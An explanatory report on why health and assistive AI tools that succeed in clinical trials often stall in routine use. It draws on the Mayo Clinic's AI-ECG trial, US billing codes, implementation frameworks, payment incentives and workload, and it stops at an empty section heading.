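# Why Health and Assistive AI That Succeeds in Clinical Studies Stalls in Everyday Use

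## From a successful study to everyday use

Assistive AI in health care is software that helps a clinician, a patient or a disabled person do something but leaves the decision or the action to that person. Examples include programs that mark suspicious spots on a scan, apps that coach patients through treatment for insomnia, and devices that read text aloud to blind people. Many of these tools do well in clinical studies and then stall: few clinics adopt them, few patients get them, or people stop using them once the study team has left. The problem is older than AI, and Fayaz-Bakhsh, Tania and colleagues (2026), in *What is Implementation Science; and Why It Matters*, repeat a much-cited average of 17 years between the evidence for a new practice and its routine use. Implementation science is the study of how proven practices do or do not become routine.

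The route from study to clinic is easiest to follow with one example, a program that reads electrocardiograms. An electrocardiogram (ECG) is a cheap, routine recording of the heart's electrical activity, but it does not directly show how well the heart pumps. To measure that, doctors order an echocardiogram, an ultrasound scan that gives the ejection fraction, which is the share of the blood in the heart's main pumping chamber that leaves it with each beat. Doctors can treat a low ejection fraction, but they often miss it because many people who have one have no symptoms yet. Researchers at the Mayo Clinic, a large US hospital group, tested software that detects faint signs of a low ejection fraction in an ordinary ECG and suggests that the doctor consider an ultrasound.

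*Artificial intelligence-enabled electrocardiograms for identification of patients with low ejection fraction* (2021) reports the results of their trial, EAGLE. They randomly assigned 120 primary care teams to receive the software's results or to carry on as usual, and followed 22,641 adults with no history of heart failure. Within 90 days of the ECG, 2.1% of patients in the AI group had a new diagnosis of low ejection fraction, compared with 1.6% in the other group. That is roughly one extra diagnosis for every 200 people screened. Overall ultrasound use was similar in the two groups (19.2% and 18.2%), so the gain came mostly from scanning different people.

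### What a good result measures

Efficacy is the benefit a tool produces under the controlled conditions of a study, while effectiveness is the benefit it produces for ordinary users in ordinary care. Trials lean towards measuring one or the other. Explanatory trials test whether a tool can work at all, so researchers set up favourable conditions, with carefully chosen participants, trained staff and close follow-up. Pragmatic trials test whether the tool works in normal care, so researchers change as little about that care as possible.

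EAGLE was a pragmatic trial, in which the ECGs came from routine care and the doctors were free to ignore the software. Such a trial gets closer to effectiveness than an explanatory one, but EAGLE's study team still provided support that a clinic buying the same product would not get. *Provider Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence–Guided Screening for Low Ejection Fraction* (Barry, Zhu and colleagues, 2022) describes follow-up emails to doctors who had neither ordered the ultrasound nor given a reason for declining it. Without those emails, the 2.1% might well drop.

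EAGLE also counted diagnoses, a surrogate endpoint that stands in for the outcomes patients care about, here staying alive and out of hospital. Ahmed, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence‐Enabled Electrocardiogram Screening for Detection of Low Ejection Fraction*, pooled EAGLE with later trials in Taiwan and Nigeria and again found about one extra diagnosis per 204 people screened. They rate the certainty of this finding as high in their text but low in their table, which is the safer guide because it includes reasons, such as differing thresholds and follow-up periods. More diagnoses probably lead to better health, since treatments for a weak heart exist. But as the review *Artificial intelligence–enabled electrocardiography for assessment of left ventricular systolic dysfunction* points out, neither the EAGLE team nor the Taiwanese team designed its trial to show that.

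Other terms describe what happens to the tool rather than to the patient. Adoption is the decision of an organisation or clinician to start using it. Reach is the share of eligible people who actually receive or use it. Both terms appear in RE-AIM, a common scheme for evaluating health programmes, named after reach, effectiveness, adoption, implementation and maintenance. *RE-AIM Planning and Evaluation Framework* applies reach and effectiveness to the people a programme should benefit, adoption and implementation to staff and settings, and maintenance to both. Reach and adoption are usually given as percentages, with different denominators. Healthcare Economist's *How to use the RE-AIM framework to evaluate public health interventions* (2024) divides the number of participants by the size of the target population to get reach, and counts adoption as a percentage of possible settings and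 staff.

Maintenance is close to what many researchers call sustainment, which is continued routine use after study staff, grants and pilot money have gone. Teaching slides from Dartmouth (2026) place its measurement at various points after the project ends, which by definition excludes most trial data. Abandonment means giving up a tool after starting to use it. A clinic that never bought the ECG software has not abandoned it. This distinction matters because a reminder or a better screen cannot help a clinic that has no licence.

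### Two meanings of "assistive"

"Assistive" broadly describes help that leaves the decision with a person, but it has a narrower meaning in American medical billing. US doctors and hospitals claim payment using standard numbers called CPT codes, which the American Medical Association (AMA) maintains. An appendix to the code set sorts AI services into three classes by what the software outputs, and "assistive" is the lowest.

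The AMA's editorial panel revised the definitions in *CPT Appendix S* in May 2026. Under the new wording, assistive software supplies clinically relevant data but doesn't derive a number, score or category from them or draw conclusions; a physician or other qualified professional has to interpret the output and write the report. Augmentative software produces a new measurement or category, such as an index or a risk score, that contributes to the patient's care, but it doesn't interpret the result independently. Autonomous software derives such values and interprets them without a physician taking part at the time. The autonomous class has three levels. At Level I, the software recommends a diagnosis or an action, and a physician accepts or rejects it. At Level II, the action goes ahead unless someone stops it beforehand. At Level III, the software starts the action itself, and the action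 continues until a physician intervenes.

This wording takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the AMA's *How CPT® codes pave the path for AI in clinical practice*. The older text, in the AMA's *Appendix S* (2025), gives an example of each class: the AI-read ECG is assistive, an estimate of blood flow in the coronary arteries is augmentative, and a form of retinal imaging is autonomous. It defines assistive software as detecting data "without analysis", which doesn't fit the ECG program well, since that program turns ten seconds of voltage readings into a likelihood of heart disease. The revision drops that phrase. According to the AMA's *CPT Editorial Panel strengthens AI taxonomy to keep pace with tech*, applicants and reviewers had asked for a clearer distinction, particularly between assistive and augmentative, and the panel has by now accepted 43 codes classified under the scheme.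 The distinction is still narrow, since assistive output may include the words "risk for" but a "risk score" is augmentative.

The broad meaning of "assistive" covers the assistive and augmentative billing classes and Level I of the autonomous class, where a physician still decides. It also covers many things that have no billing class, such as a reading aid that a blind person buys in a shop. It excludes Level III, and also Level II, because Level II software acts unless somebody objects. In this report, "assistive" has the broad meaning except where billing is the subject.

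### The steps and who decides them

Between a good trial and a tool that people use every week lie several decisions, and different people make them.

| Step | Who decides | What they want to know |
|---|---|---|
| Study | Researchers and their funders | Does the tool change the chosen endpoint? |
| Authorisation | A regulator, in the US the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) | Is it safe and accurate enough for its stated use? |
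| Billing code | The AMA's editorial panel | Is this a distinct service, and do clinicians really perform it? |
| Coverage | Medicare (US public insurance for older and disabled people) and other insurers | Do patients gain enough to justify the cost? |
| Purchase | Managers of a hospital or clinic | Will it earn or save more than it costs? |
| Technical integration | IT and security staff, with the suppliers of record systems | Can it connect to existing systems safely? |
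| First use | The clinician or the patient | Is it worth acting on in this case, today? |
| Continued use | Clinicians and patients, and whoever renews the contract | Is it still worth the time and money? |

The ECG software's trial result came in 2021, and the FDA (2023) cleared a commercial version, sold by Anumana, on 28 September 2023. The agency found it "substantially equivalent" to an ECG program already on the market for a different heart condition. The clinical evidence was a separate, retrospective accuracy study of 16,000 patient records from four US health systems. The software caught 84.5% of the people with an ejection fraction of 40% or less and correctly left 83.6% of the others unflagged. Because the condition was uncommon, only 30.5% of the people it flagged had it. The trial and the accuracy study tested slightly different claims. EAGLE tested whether doctors act on a flag,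 which the accuracy study did not measure, and its main threshold was an ejection fraction of 50% or less.

The steps do not always come in order. The billing codes for AI-read ECGs took effect on 1 January 2023 (DAIC, 2022), almost nine months before the FDA cleared Anumana's product. They are Category III codes, which are temporary and mainly let the AMA and medical societies track how often clinicians use a new technology. A permanent Category I code requires wide use and a substantial clinical literature, and a second AMA committee then values the physician's work. Most AI for medical imaging will probably never get a code of its own. Eric Rubin, who advises the AMA on codes on behalf of the American College of Radiology, explains in Radiology Business' *Radiology dominates FDA-cleared AI, but reimbursement lags far behind* that insurers already pay radiologists to find fractures and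 lung nodules, so a separate code for software that finds them would mean paying twice.

The AMA states that a code guarantees neither coverage nor payment. Medicare set a national rate of $128.90 for the ECG codes from January 2025, according to a vendor's announcement reported by Shryock (2025). Another vendor's document, Tempus' *CPT Coding Guide Assistive Algorithmic ECG for Cardiac Dysfunction*, lists the service as separately payable in hospital outpatient departments. Insurers deciding on coverage also want to know what an extra diagnosis is worth, which EAGLE alone cannot show. The economic model in *Cost-Effectiveness of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Electrocardiograms for Early Detection of Low Ejection Fraction* therefore takes the number of diagnoses from EAGLE and the later course of the illness largely from other published trials. The rules are also changing. In November 2026,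 CMS, the agency that runs Medicare, issued a roadmap on clinical AI, which Bettelheim and Owens (2026), in *Billing for AI*, describe as the most concrete step yet towards insurance cover for AI as a form of care.

Managers who buy the software can set income from a payable billing code against its price. Where there is no such code, Radiology Business reports, the return has to come from other sources, such as faster work or fewer repeat scans. Those savings are harder to include in a budget, and they may go to a different department from the one that pays for the software.

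Then someone has to install the tool. According to the FDA summary, Anumana's product has no screen of its own. It takes in a digital ECG from a hospital's record or ECG system and returns a result for that system to display. During EAGLE, this connection was only partly finished. The report was in the patient's electronic record, but the alert reached the doctor by email because of security issues, FDA regulations and IT barriers. Barry and colleagues say the doctors knew nothing about these obstacles. They suggest that it might have helped to test the tool silently before the launch, running it on live cases without showing its output to anyone treating the patients.

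When clinicians first use a tool, it has to fit into their working day. Barry and colleagues interviewed 29 primary care clinicians after they had taken part in the trial. All of them could explain what the software was for, but they rarely opened the report after getting the email, and some did not know whether they were supposed to follow up an ECG that another department had ordered. *Artificial intelligence-enabled electrocardiograms for identification of patients with low ejection fraction* reports that 49.6% of flagged patients in the AI group had an ultrasound, against 38.1% of comparable patients in the other group. The alerts led to more ultrasounds, but about half the flagged patients still did not have one. Adoption also varied considerably among clinicians. The Mayo Clinic reported that high adopters of the tool were twice as likely as low adopters to diagnose a low ejection fraction,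 though this is partly to be expected, since doctors who order more scans are likely to find more cases.

A trial with a 90-day endpoint provides little evidence about continued use. Contracts come up for renewal, staff leave, and the product changes. For example, the FDA (2025) cleared a later version of Anumana's software in July 2025, and a hospital that wants it has to install and check it. The rival explanations for the stall differ largely over which of these steps is the cause.

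### How the losses multiply

An example with invented figures shows how losses accumulate over several steps. Suppose 1,000 patients are eligible for a digital therapeutic, which is software that itself delivers a treatment. Of these, 400 (40%) attend clinics that have adopted it. Clinicians there offer it to half of them, 200 people. Of those, 60% activate it, so 120 start the programme, and half of the 120 finish, leaving 60 of the original 1,000.

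1,000 × 0.40 × 0.50 × 0.60 × 0.50 = 60

If the tool helps 20 of every 100 people who finish, 12 people benefit. Applying the trial result to all 1,000 would have given an estimate of 200.

Few people benefit because the four rates in the chain multiply, even though none looks disastrous alone. Most clinics would be fairly pleased if 60% of their patients activated something. Yet even if all four rates were 80%, only about 410 people would finish and 82 would benefit. Improving delivery can therefore help as many people as improving the product. Doubling the product's success rate to 40 in 100 would raise the number who benefit to 24, and so would getting everyone who starts to finish.

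The calculation rests on assumptions that often don't hold in practice. It counts no benefit for people who complete only part of the treatment. Partial treatment may do some good, in which case 12 is too low. It also assumes that people who finish in ordinary care respond as well as those who finished in the trial, where they had reminders and attentive staff. If they respond less well, 12 is too high. Finally, the 20 in 100 must be the rate among people who finished treatment. Many randomised trials report results for everyone assigned to the tool, including dropouts. Those results already include part of the loss from people not finishing, so multiplying them by the completion rate would subtract that part twice.

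The same product can look successful or almost unused depending on the denominator. Its maker can truthfully report that 60 of 120 users, or 50%, complete the programme, while an insurer counting all eligible patients sees 6%. Reach is 12% if it counts patients who activated the software and 20% if it counts everyone who was offered it. The 40% at the start is a share of patients, and if large clinics adopted first, the share of clinics could be far smaller.

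## The main explanations for the stall

Researchers, manufacturers and insurers disagree about where in this chain the losses arise. Some think the studies tested something buyers don't much care about. Manufacturers tend to blame the payment system, because the organisation that buys a tool often isn't the one that saves money. Many social scientists see the tool as a small part of a larger reorganisation that nobody planned or paid for. Others suggest that using the tool may take more effort than it's worth to the users. Some think slow uptake is appropriate where mistakes can injure people. Several explanations can be true of the same product, but they call for different remedies.

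### Studies that answer a different question

Managers deciding on a purchase want to know whether a tool will help their own patients at a price they can afford. Researchers often study a narrower question, partly because they work with the data they have. Sokol, Fackler and Vogt (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence Should Genuinely Support Clinical Reasoning and Decision Making*, argue that developers choose tasks such as predicting death in intensive care mainly because the data exist and the results are easy to score. They describe two patients whose measurements match at a single moment, although one is recovering and ready to go home and the other is getting worse and will soon need critical care. A model that uses only that moment's readings gives both the same prediction. It could do well on a benchmark and still be of little use to a doctor.

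*Beyond Adoption* (Greenhalgh, Wherton and colleagues, 2017) describes a similar mismatch in commercial terms. Investors and regulators look for early signs that a product is safe, works and can make money, while the people who pay for care look for a benefit to patients and a service they can afford to run. Evidence that satisfies investors may not interest payers at all. EAGLE's count of diagnoses is a mild example of this mismatch.

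A sepsis alarm made by Epic, a supplier of electronic patient records, is a more serious case. Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor write in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute) that the alarm looked accurate in internal tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals and swamped doctors with false alerts. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics. The internal tests therefore partly measured how well the software could recognise sepsis that a doctor had already spotted, and hospitals don't need an alarm for those cases.

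But hospitals installed Epic's alarm. If buyers were waiting for the right kind of study, it should have stalled much earlier, so poor evidence seems to be a better explanation for why buyers abandon tools than for why they don't adopt them.

A Norwegian case suggests that buyers may want evidence that a tool works at their own hospital. *Implementing a Commercial AI Fracture Detection Tool in Health Care* (Severinsen, Silsand and colleagues, 2026) describes how the Vestre Viken hospital trust bought BoneView, software that looks for fractures on x-rays. BoneView had the European certificate for medical devices and more clinical documentation than its competitors, but clinicians still didn't trust it. The trust then ran it on 1,600 images from its first hospital. The results roughly matched the manufacturer's figures for ordinary x-rays, and the clinicians began to trust the software. They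 had learned little new about its general accuracy, but they now knew it worked on their own images, which no published trial could have shown them.

If tools stall because of the endpoints chosen for their trials, tools tested on survival, symptoms or cost should spread further than equally accurate tools tested on detection rates. Tools should also show less benefit in trials that measure outcomes than in trials that measure detection rates.

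### Who pays and who saves

A measure that is worth the money overall may never happen if one organisation pays for it and another collects the savings, because each acts sensibly within its own budget. This is the wrong-pocket problem. NEWDIGS's *The Wrong Pocket Problem* gives the example of an American employer that pays its staff's medical bills directly and covers early detection and treatment for an employee with Alzheimer's disease. The savings come ten or fifteen years later, by which time the employee has changed jobs or moved to Medicare.

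Frequent changes of insurer make the problem worse. In a Michigan survey reported by The Health Care Blog, 72% of people with insurance through an employer kept the same plan from one year to the next. The figure was 62% for people on Medicaid, the public insurance for people on low incomes, and 47% for people who bought their own plan. Some people who switched plans probably stayed with the same insurer, so the survey somewhat overstates how often people change insurers.

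An example with invented costs shows how much this can matter. Suppose a tool costs $300 per patient and saves $100 a year for five years. The total saving is $500, so the tool is worth buying for the health system as a whole. An insurer that keeps 72% of its members each year can expect to collect much less:

$100 × (1 + 0.72 + 0.72² + 0.72³ + 0.72⁴) ≈ $288

That insurer loses $12 on every patient. One that keeps 47% of its patients collects about $184 and loses $116. If all insurers bought the tool, each would also take on patients whom its rivals had treated, and the losses would largely cancel out. But an insurer that buys it first mostly pays for its rivals' savings. In *Coverage Churn and Incentives for Prevention and Innovation*, Graves calls this a temporal externality because part of the benefit goes to whoever insures the patient later.

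Manufacturers also complain that the way American fee schedules set prices suits labour and equipment but fits software badly. AdvaMed (2026), the device industry's trade association, points out that a hospital using AI pays for staff training, cybersecurity and hardware as well as a licence. Medicare usually treats these as indirect costs and doesn't reimburse them. It does pay hospitals extra for some new devices used in outpatient care, but software on a server can't qualify because the device must touch human tissue and a clinician must implant it, insert it or apply it to a wound or other skin lesion.

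AdvaMed also describes a circular problem with billing codes. A permanent code requires wide use, but wide use is hard to reach with a temporary Category III code, because many insurers regard these codes as a mark of experimental technology and pay nothing or less than the service costs. *Why AI Is Good for Our Health but May Hurt Our Wallets* (2024) similarly concludes that buying AI adds a new cost on top of the old ones, because AI has to fit into existing ways of paying for care or technology.

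The best-known holder of this view is Corey McCann, who led Pear Therapeutics, a maker of digital therapeutics for addiction and insomnia. When Pear filed for bankruptcy in April 2023, he blamed the payers. Managed Healthcare Executive's *Pear Therapeutics Files For Bankruptcy* (2023) quotes him as saying they can "deny payment for therapies that are clinically necessary, effective, and cost saving". If McCann is right, the denials are puzzling, since an insurer should want a product that saves it money. The wrong-pocket problem would explain them if the savings came late or went elsewhere, but a simpler possibility is that the insurers didn't believe in the savings.

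Some digital health programmes cost more than they save, which is a good reason not to pay for them. *How well do digital health interventions work?*, by the American insurer Oscar Health, reviews figures from a Peterson study of digital diabetes programmes. People who activated a programme lowered their HbA1c, a measure of blood sugar, by 0.23 to 0.6 percentage points. The study's estimated savings were $6 to $15 per member per month, but the programmes cost about $49, three to eight times as much. This estimate assumes that each percentage-point reduction in HbA1c lowers a patient's medical costs by 1.7%. Even if the true figure were twice that, the programmes would still cost more than they saved.

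This is a strong reply because it doesn't matter who receives the savings if they are smaller than the price. The problem may be general. Graves notes that most prevention doesn't save money, and the Peterson Health Technology Institute (PHTI) concludes from its assessments of more than 60 digital tools that gains in efficiency do not automatically lower costs. Manufacturers can fairly answer that insurers pay for many drugs that don't save money, because those drugs make patients better. On that view, a digital therapeutic should only have to improve health enough to justify its price, which is a lower standard than saving as much as it costs.

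If payment is the main obstacle, use should rise soon after a tool gets a code, a price and coverage. Health systems with a single budget, where the payer also collects the savings, should adopt more of these tools than fragmented systems do. PHTI describes new Medicare payment models that pay for measured improvements in health, which will provide another test.

### A small part of a larger change

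New technology often raises productivity only after spending on training, new routines and sometimes new buildings, which economists call complementary investment. The standard example, which the Knight First Amendment Institute essay takes from the historian Paul David, is electricity in factories. For nearly 40 years after Edison opened his first central generating station, electric power did little for productivity. The gains came when owners rearranged whole factories around the production line and changed how they hired, trained and organised their workers. Hospitals face the same difficulty on a smaller scale, since software that reads an x-ray in two minutes saves the patient no time if they still have to wait three hours for a radiologist.

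The most influential account of this kind in health care is the NASSS framework (non-adoption, abandonment, scale-up, spread and sustainability). Greenhalgh and colleagues, who developed it, reviewed 28 earlier frameworks and followed six British technology programmes for up to three years, including programmes for video consultations, pendant alarms and GPS trackers for people with dementia-like impairments. NASSS sorts possible sources of trouble into seven domains. The table applies them to BoneView, using what Severinsen and colleagues found at Vestre Viken.

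| Domain | What it covers | BoneView at Vestre Viken |
|---|---|---|
| Condition | How predictable the illness is, and what other problems patients have | Suspected fractures carry fairly low risk, but the software was less reliable for children and older people |
| Technology | Reliability, the kind of information it gives, the support users need, dependence on one supplier | Results took one to five minutes, and the links to hospital record systems were incomplete |
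| Value proposition | Whether the developer can make money and whether patients and payers gain | The imaging department paid, while patients and the emergency department gained most |
| Adopters | What staff, patients and family carers have to do differently | Radiographers, who take the x-rays, began sorting patients; the trust had not consulted them beforehand |
| Organisation | Spare capacity, readiness, the funding decision, changes to routines | The trust went one hospital at a time and held workshops at each |
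| Wider context | Regulation, payment, professional bodies, politics | Norway had little experience of buying clinical AI, and privacy law made European data hosting essential |
| Adaptation over time | Whether the tool and the service can change, and how the organisation handles surprises | Major changes to the software would need new certification, and radiologists feared that trainees would lose practice |

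Within each domain, a programme can be simple (predictable, with few parts), complicated (with many interacting parts or issues) or complex (with parts that change and affect each other unpredictably). Greenhalgh and colleagues found that complicated programmes were difficult but possible to introduce, whereas programmes that were complex in several domains rarely, if ever, became routine.

BoneView fits that pattern reasonably well. Most of its problems look complicated rather than complex, and by December 2023 all five of the trust's sites were using it. The main gain came from a change in staff roles. Previously, patients went back to the emergency department and often waited hours for a radiologist. With BoneView, radiographers used the software's result to send patients with a fracture to orthopaedics and to send most of those without one home. Doubtful cases still went to a radiologist.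 In the first six months, 1,500 patients went home at once, and patients waited about 55 fewer days in total, or about 53 minutes each if the whole saving went to those 1,500. Radiologists still checked every image the next day, so the software had not yet reduced their workload as intended.

NASSS also draws on the cases of two products that helped families organise care for a relative, which together come close to a natural experiment. A small software company sold one to care organisations and initially expected that nobody would need training or support. Fewer than five families actively used it. A carers' charity developed the other with its users, advertised it by mass mailing and planned a helpdesk from the start, and more than 1,000 families used it. That gap is very large for two products that did much the same job, though support can't explain all of it because they also differed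 in design and price.

Another common scheme in this field is normalisation process theory, developed by the sociologists Carl May and Tracy Finch. It describes four kinds of work needed to make a practice routine: people have to make sense of the practice (coherence), get others to commit to it (cognitive participation), carry it out (collective action), and assess and adjust it (reflexive monitoring). Coherence was missing in EAGLE when doctors didn't know whether they were supposed to follow up another department's ECG.

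The Consolidated Framework for Implementation Research (CFIR) sorts influences on implementation into five domains: the innovation, the outer setting of policy and regulation, the inner setting of the organisation, the individuals, and the implementation process. Nilsen, Hald and Neher (2026), in *When is AI "just another innovation"?*, find that CFIR suits AI tools that stay fixed after installation but is less suited to tools that change, because it is largely based on the assumption that an innovation stays the same after its introduction. A supplier's update, or a change in the patients a hospital treats, can alter how well a model performs. Nilsen and colleagues therefore recommend treating implementation as care for the tool throughout its life.

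All these frameworks can be criticised for covering many factors but predicting little. Any failure will fit somewhere among NASSS's seven domains, so no failure can count against the framework. Greenhalgh and colleagues largely concede this. They offer NASSS as a guide for discussion and do not think it allows "firm predictions" about which element will prove decisive. Their rule about complexity can be tested, but only if someone rates a programme before knowing how it turned out. Severinsen and colleagues used NASSS from the purchasing stage onwards, but only for one product, which succeeded. They found it weak at tracking how work and opinions changed over time.

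The field has also done little to test its frameworks against each other. *Bridging the Gap* (Peek, Capurro and colleagues, 2025) cites a review of 202 qualitative studies of decision-support software. Only 70 of the studies used a theory or framework. Those 70 studies used 50 different ones, 40 of which appeared only once.

*The Adoption Gap as architecture, not Behavior*, a preprint from May 2026, attributes the stall to seven decisions that come before deployment. These include where in the workflow the output appears, who has the right to decide, who is accountable for mistakes, how staff correct errors and to whom they escalate problems. The preprint argues that if a hospital leaves these matters vague, clinicians will dismiss alerts however accurate the model is. It criticises the NASSS and CFIR frameworks as repair tools used after a hospital has decided to go ahead.

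This explanation is more specific than NASSS, and a hospital could act on it. The criticism of NASSS is not quite fair, since Greenhalgh and colleagues proposed using it at the design stage. The evidence is also weaker than the claim. It is 12 published cases, re-coded to fit the seven decisions, and anyone who already knows a project failed can usually find a decision that someone left vague. A better test would be to ask hospitals about the seven decisions before launch and see whether those with clear answers keep their tools longer.

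If organisational change is the main obstacle, the same product should succeed in some hospitals and fail in others. Success should depend more on training staff and redesigning their work than on small differences in accuracy, and the benefits should appear well after a hospital buys the product.

### What daily use costs the user

A tool can be worth buying for a hospital even if it isn't worth the effort for the clinicians who have to use it. Every alert takes a clinician's time and attention, while most of the benefit goes to patients or to the hospital's finances. Clinicians in that position can stop opening the tool without ever opposing it.

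Staff often cite the extra work that these tools create. Peek and colleagues compare five reviews of what people involved with decision-support software say about it, and find that disruption to clinical work and extra workload are often named as key barriers. In one of those reviews, which covered 48 studies in primary care, workload was the greatest barrier. Sokol and colleagues also list time and mental effort among the reasons doctors ignore AI tools.

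False alarms add to staff's work. Epic has since produced a second version of its sepsis alarm, and *The Adoption Gap as architecture, not Behavior* cites a 2026 study of it at several hospitals. The new version was much better at telling patients with sepsis from the rest, but only 13% to 26% of its alerts were correct, so staff had to check between four and eight alerts to find one real case. If each check took three minutes (an invented figure), that would be roughly 12 to 23 minutes per case. This work is worthwhile if the alert arrives before anyone suspects sepsis, but not if the doctor has already started treatment, and accuracy figures alone don't distinguish between these situations.

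Small delays can also matter. At Vestre Viken, a radiographer might handle up to 60 x-rays in a shift, and BoneView often took two to five minutes per patient. At one x-ray per patient, 60 x-rays would mean two to five hours of waiting, though radiographers can presumably do other things for some of that time.

Patients and families face the same trade-off. Greenhalgh and colleagues followed seven people with cognitive impairment who agreed to use GPS trackers so that they could go out safely. Each tracker needed a lot of adjustment, as did the routines of the people responding to it. After 18 months, only three of the seven were still using one. Seven people are far too few to give a reliable rate of continued use, but the study shows how much work a seemingly simple device can create.

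Effort alone may not explain the stall. The radiographers at Vestre Viken spent more time on each patient than before, and some of them resented it, yet they used BoneView because it let them send patients home. People will tolerate a lot of inconvenience for a benefit they can see. Greenhalgh and colleagues also found that staff only occasionally refused to use a technology because it was awkward. More often, they worried about patients' safety or their own professional role.

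The evidence also comes mostly from health professionals, who supplied 70% of the findings in another review that Peek and colleagues describe. Managers supplied only 7.5%. Clinicians are likely to mention workload because they bear it, and interviews with finance directors would probably produce more about budgets.

If the burden on users is the main cause of the stall, use should start high and then fall, with the fastest drop among people who get the most alerts. Cutting alerts or clicks should raise use again, even if payment stays the same.

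### Slow uptake as proper caution

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that slow uptake is normal, and partly desirable, where errors have serious consequences. The other explanations all treat the stall as a failure. Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish the invention of AI methods, the development of products, adoption, and diffusion (the wider social process by which use spreads). Each stage has its own limit on how fast it can move, so a better model speeds up only part of the process.

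In safety-critical work, they argue, developers can't foresee every condition in which people will use a complex model, so some errors appear only in practice. Developers then have to learn in small steps, because any mistake may hurt someone. Self-driving cars took more than two decades to develop this way, whereas a program that learns chess by playing against itself can make millions of harmless mistakes in a few hours. Their main medical example is Epic's first sepsis alarm.

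They also listed about 50 uses of prediction in decisions about individuals, such as criminal risk and insurance, and found that most still relied on decades-old statistical methods. They consider safety a major reason. Habit and cost could also explain this, and they acknowledge that the causes of the lag need more study.

In their newsletter, also called AI as Normal Technology, they add that they expect AI's effects on society to be gradual even if its capabilities keep advancing fast, because the limits lie outside the software. A more capable model therefore doesn't refute their argument, which can only be tested with evidence about use.

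Others want caution for more immediate reasons. Chief Healthcare Executive (2026) reports that American nurses' unions have organized protests to demand that hospitals slow their adoption of AI, citing patient safety and staffing. The National Academy of Medicine's *The Opportunity Cost of Market Narratives in Health Care AI* argues that money spent on AI that doesn't help patients can't be used for anything else, and that hospitals should decide before deploying a system what would make them switch it off.

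The Tony Blair Institute's *The Risk of Standing Still* (2026) takes the opposing view that delay harms patients too. It argues that governments examine the risks of a new tool closely but treat the risks of doing without it as zero. A minister may have to answer for a patient injured by software, but rarely for one who was never diagnosed. The report recommends comparing each tool with the care people actually get. Kenya, for instance, has 240 radiologists for more than 56 million people, so the alternative to an AI reading of a scan may be no reading at all. Delay also doesn't stop people from using AI, since patients and some clinicians turn to unsupervised consumer products.

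It is right to compare a tool with existing care, but the comparison helps only when someone knows how well the tool works where people will use it. The Tony Blair Institute cites a sepsis algorithm in San Diego that reduced deaths in hospital by 17%, while Epic's first sepsis alarm missed most cases. A general policy of adopting sepsis software quickly or slowly would have been wrong about one of them.

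Caution does not explain well why low-risk tools stall. An insomnia app or a care-planning website is much less likely to injure anyone than a sepsis alarm, but such products stall too. Caution clearly did shape the choice of tool at Vestre Viken, where the trust began with fractures because a radiologist would catch any miss the next day. If caution is the main cause, adoption should be fastest where errors do the least harm, and the tools that hospitals hold back should do worse in later tests than the ones they accept.

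### Predictions to compare with the evidence

| Explanation | What one would expect if it is right | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Studies answer a different question | Tools with trials on outcomes or costs spread further than those with trials on detection rates | Tools with strong outcome trials stall just as often |
| The payer doesn't get the savings, and fee schedules misprice software | Use rises soon after payment starts; systems with a single budget adopt more | Use stays low after insurers start to pay, or the tool costs more than it saves anyone |
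| The tool is part of a larger change | The same product succeeds at one site and fails at another, depending on training and redesigned work | Results hardly vary between sites, or a better model succeeds without other changes |
| Daily use costs more than it returns | Use falls after the first months, and recovers when alerts or clicks are cut | People keep using burdensome tools, or drop easy ones just as fast |
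| Slow uptake is proper caution | Low-risk tools spread faster than high-risk ones; the tools held back do worse in later tests | Harmless tools stall as often as dangerous ones, or patients fare worse where hospitals wait |

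## What randomised trials show and leave untested

When an AI tool "did well in clinical studies", that can mean that it agreed with experts on stored scans, that doctors who had it found more disease, or that patients ended up healthier. Each of these claims is harder to prove than the one before and has less evidence behind it. We need to know which ones researchers tested to judge whether tools stall because the researchers tested the wrong things.

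### What the reviews of trials found

Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Clinical impact and quality of randomized controlled trials*, found 65 trials of medical prediction tools published over the previous decade. In 25 of them (38.5%), the group with the tool did no better on the main endpoint than the group without it. Most of the trials (37) tested ordinary statistical models and the other 28 tested machine learning, so this result is not specific to AI. About half the trials (50.8%) ran at a single centre. Only 17 had a low risk of bias. In those, deep learning had a smaller advantage over the older statistical models than in the full set, and other machine learning had none.

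Later reviews cover AI alone, and the broad ones report more success. *Effectiveness of Artificial Intelligence Systems in Healthcare* (Ceccarelli, Montagnani and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 54 trials, of which 40 (74.1%) favoured the AI, nine found no difference, four were mixed and one favoured the control group. An earlier review of 39 trials, summarised in *The Analytical Framework of Clinical Trials Evaluating Clinical Outcomes*, found a similar share (76.9%), and more than half of its trials were single-centre. Narrower reviews report lower success rates. *Reporting Quality of AI Intervention in Randomized Controlled Trials in Primary Care* found 11 positive trials out of 19, with a median of 335 participants. In *Randomized Controlled Trials Evaluating Artificial Intelligence in Cardiovascular Care*, AI improved clinical outcomes in five of 11 trials.

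A figure like 74% is little help in judging whether a given tool works. Ceccarelli and colleagues found no two trials of the same system in the same clinical setting, so none of the 40 successes had been repeated within their sample. Twelve of the trials compared the AI with a waiting list or nothing, which is an easy standard to beat. Another 12 compared it with a human service such as a nurse-led programme, and the other 30 with standard care. Trials with disappointing results may also be less likely to be published.

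The endpoints vary even more, with at least 30 different measures across the 54 trials. Ceccarelli and colleagues count diagnostic accuracy as a clinical outcome alongside symptoms and deaths, so a "clinical benefit" in their review can mean a higher detection rate. *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine* separates such measures from patient outcomes and concludes that AI demonstrably changes what clinicians do, but that there is considerably less evidence that it changes patient outcomes.

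An AI tool may not even change what clinicians do. *Real-World Effectiveness of AI-Enabled Clinical Decision Support in Primary Care* discusses EAGLE alongside a trial of software that searched patient records for signs of dementia. The software alone did not increase diagnoses (10.3% of patients, against 12.4% with usual care). When researchers combined it with a questionnaire for patients, 15.4% were diagnosed. The trial doesn't show whether the questionnaire would have done as well by itself.

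### Counting the trials behind authorised devices

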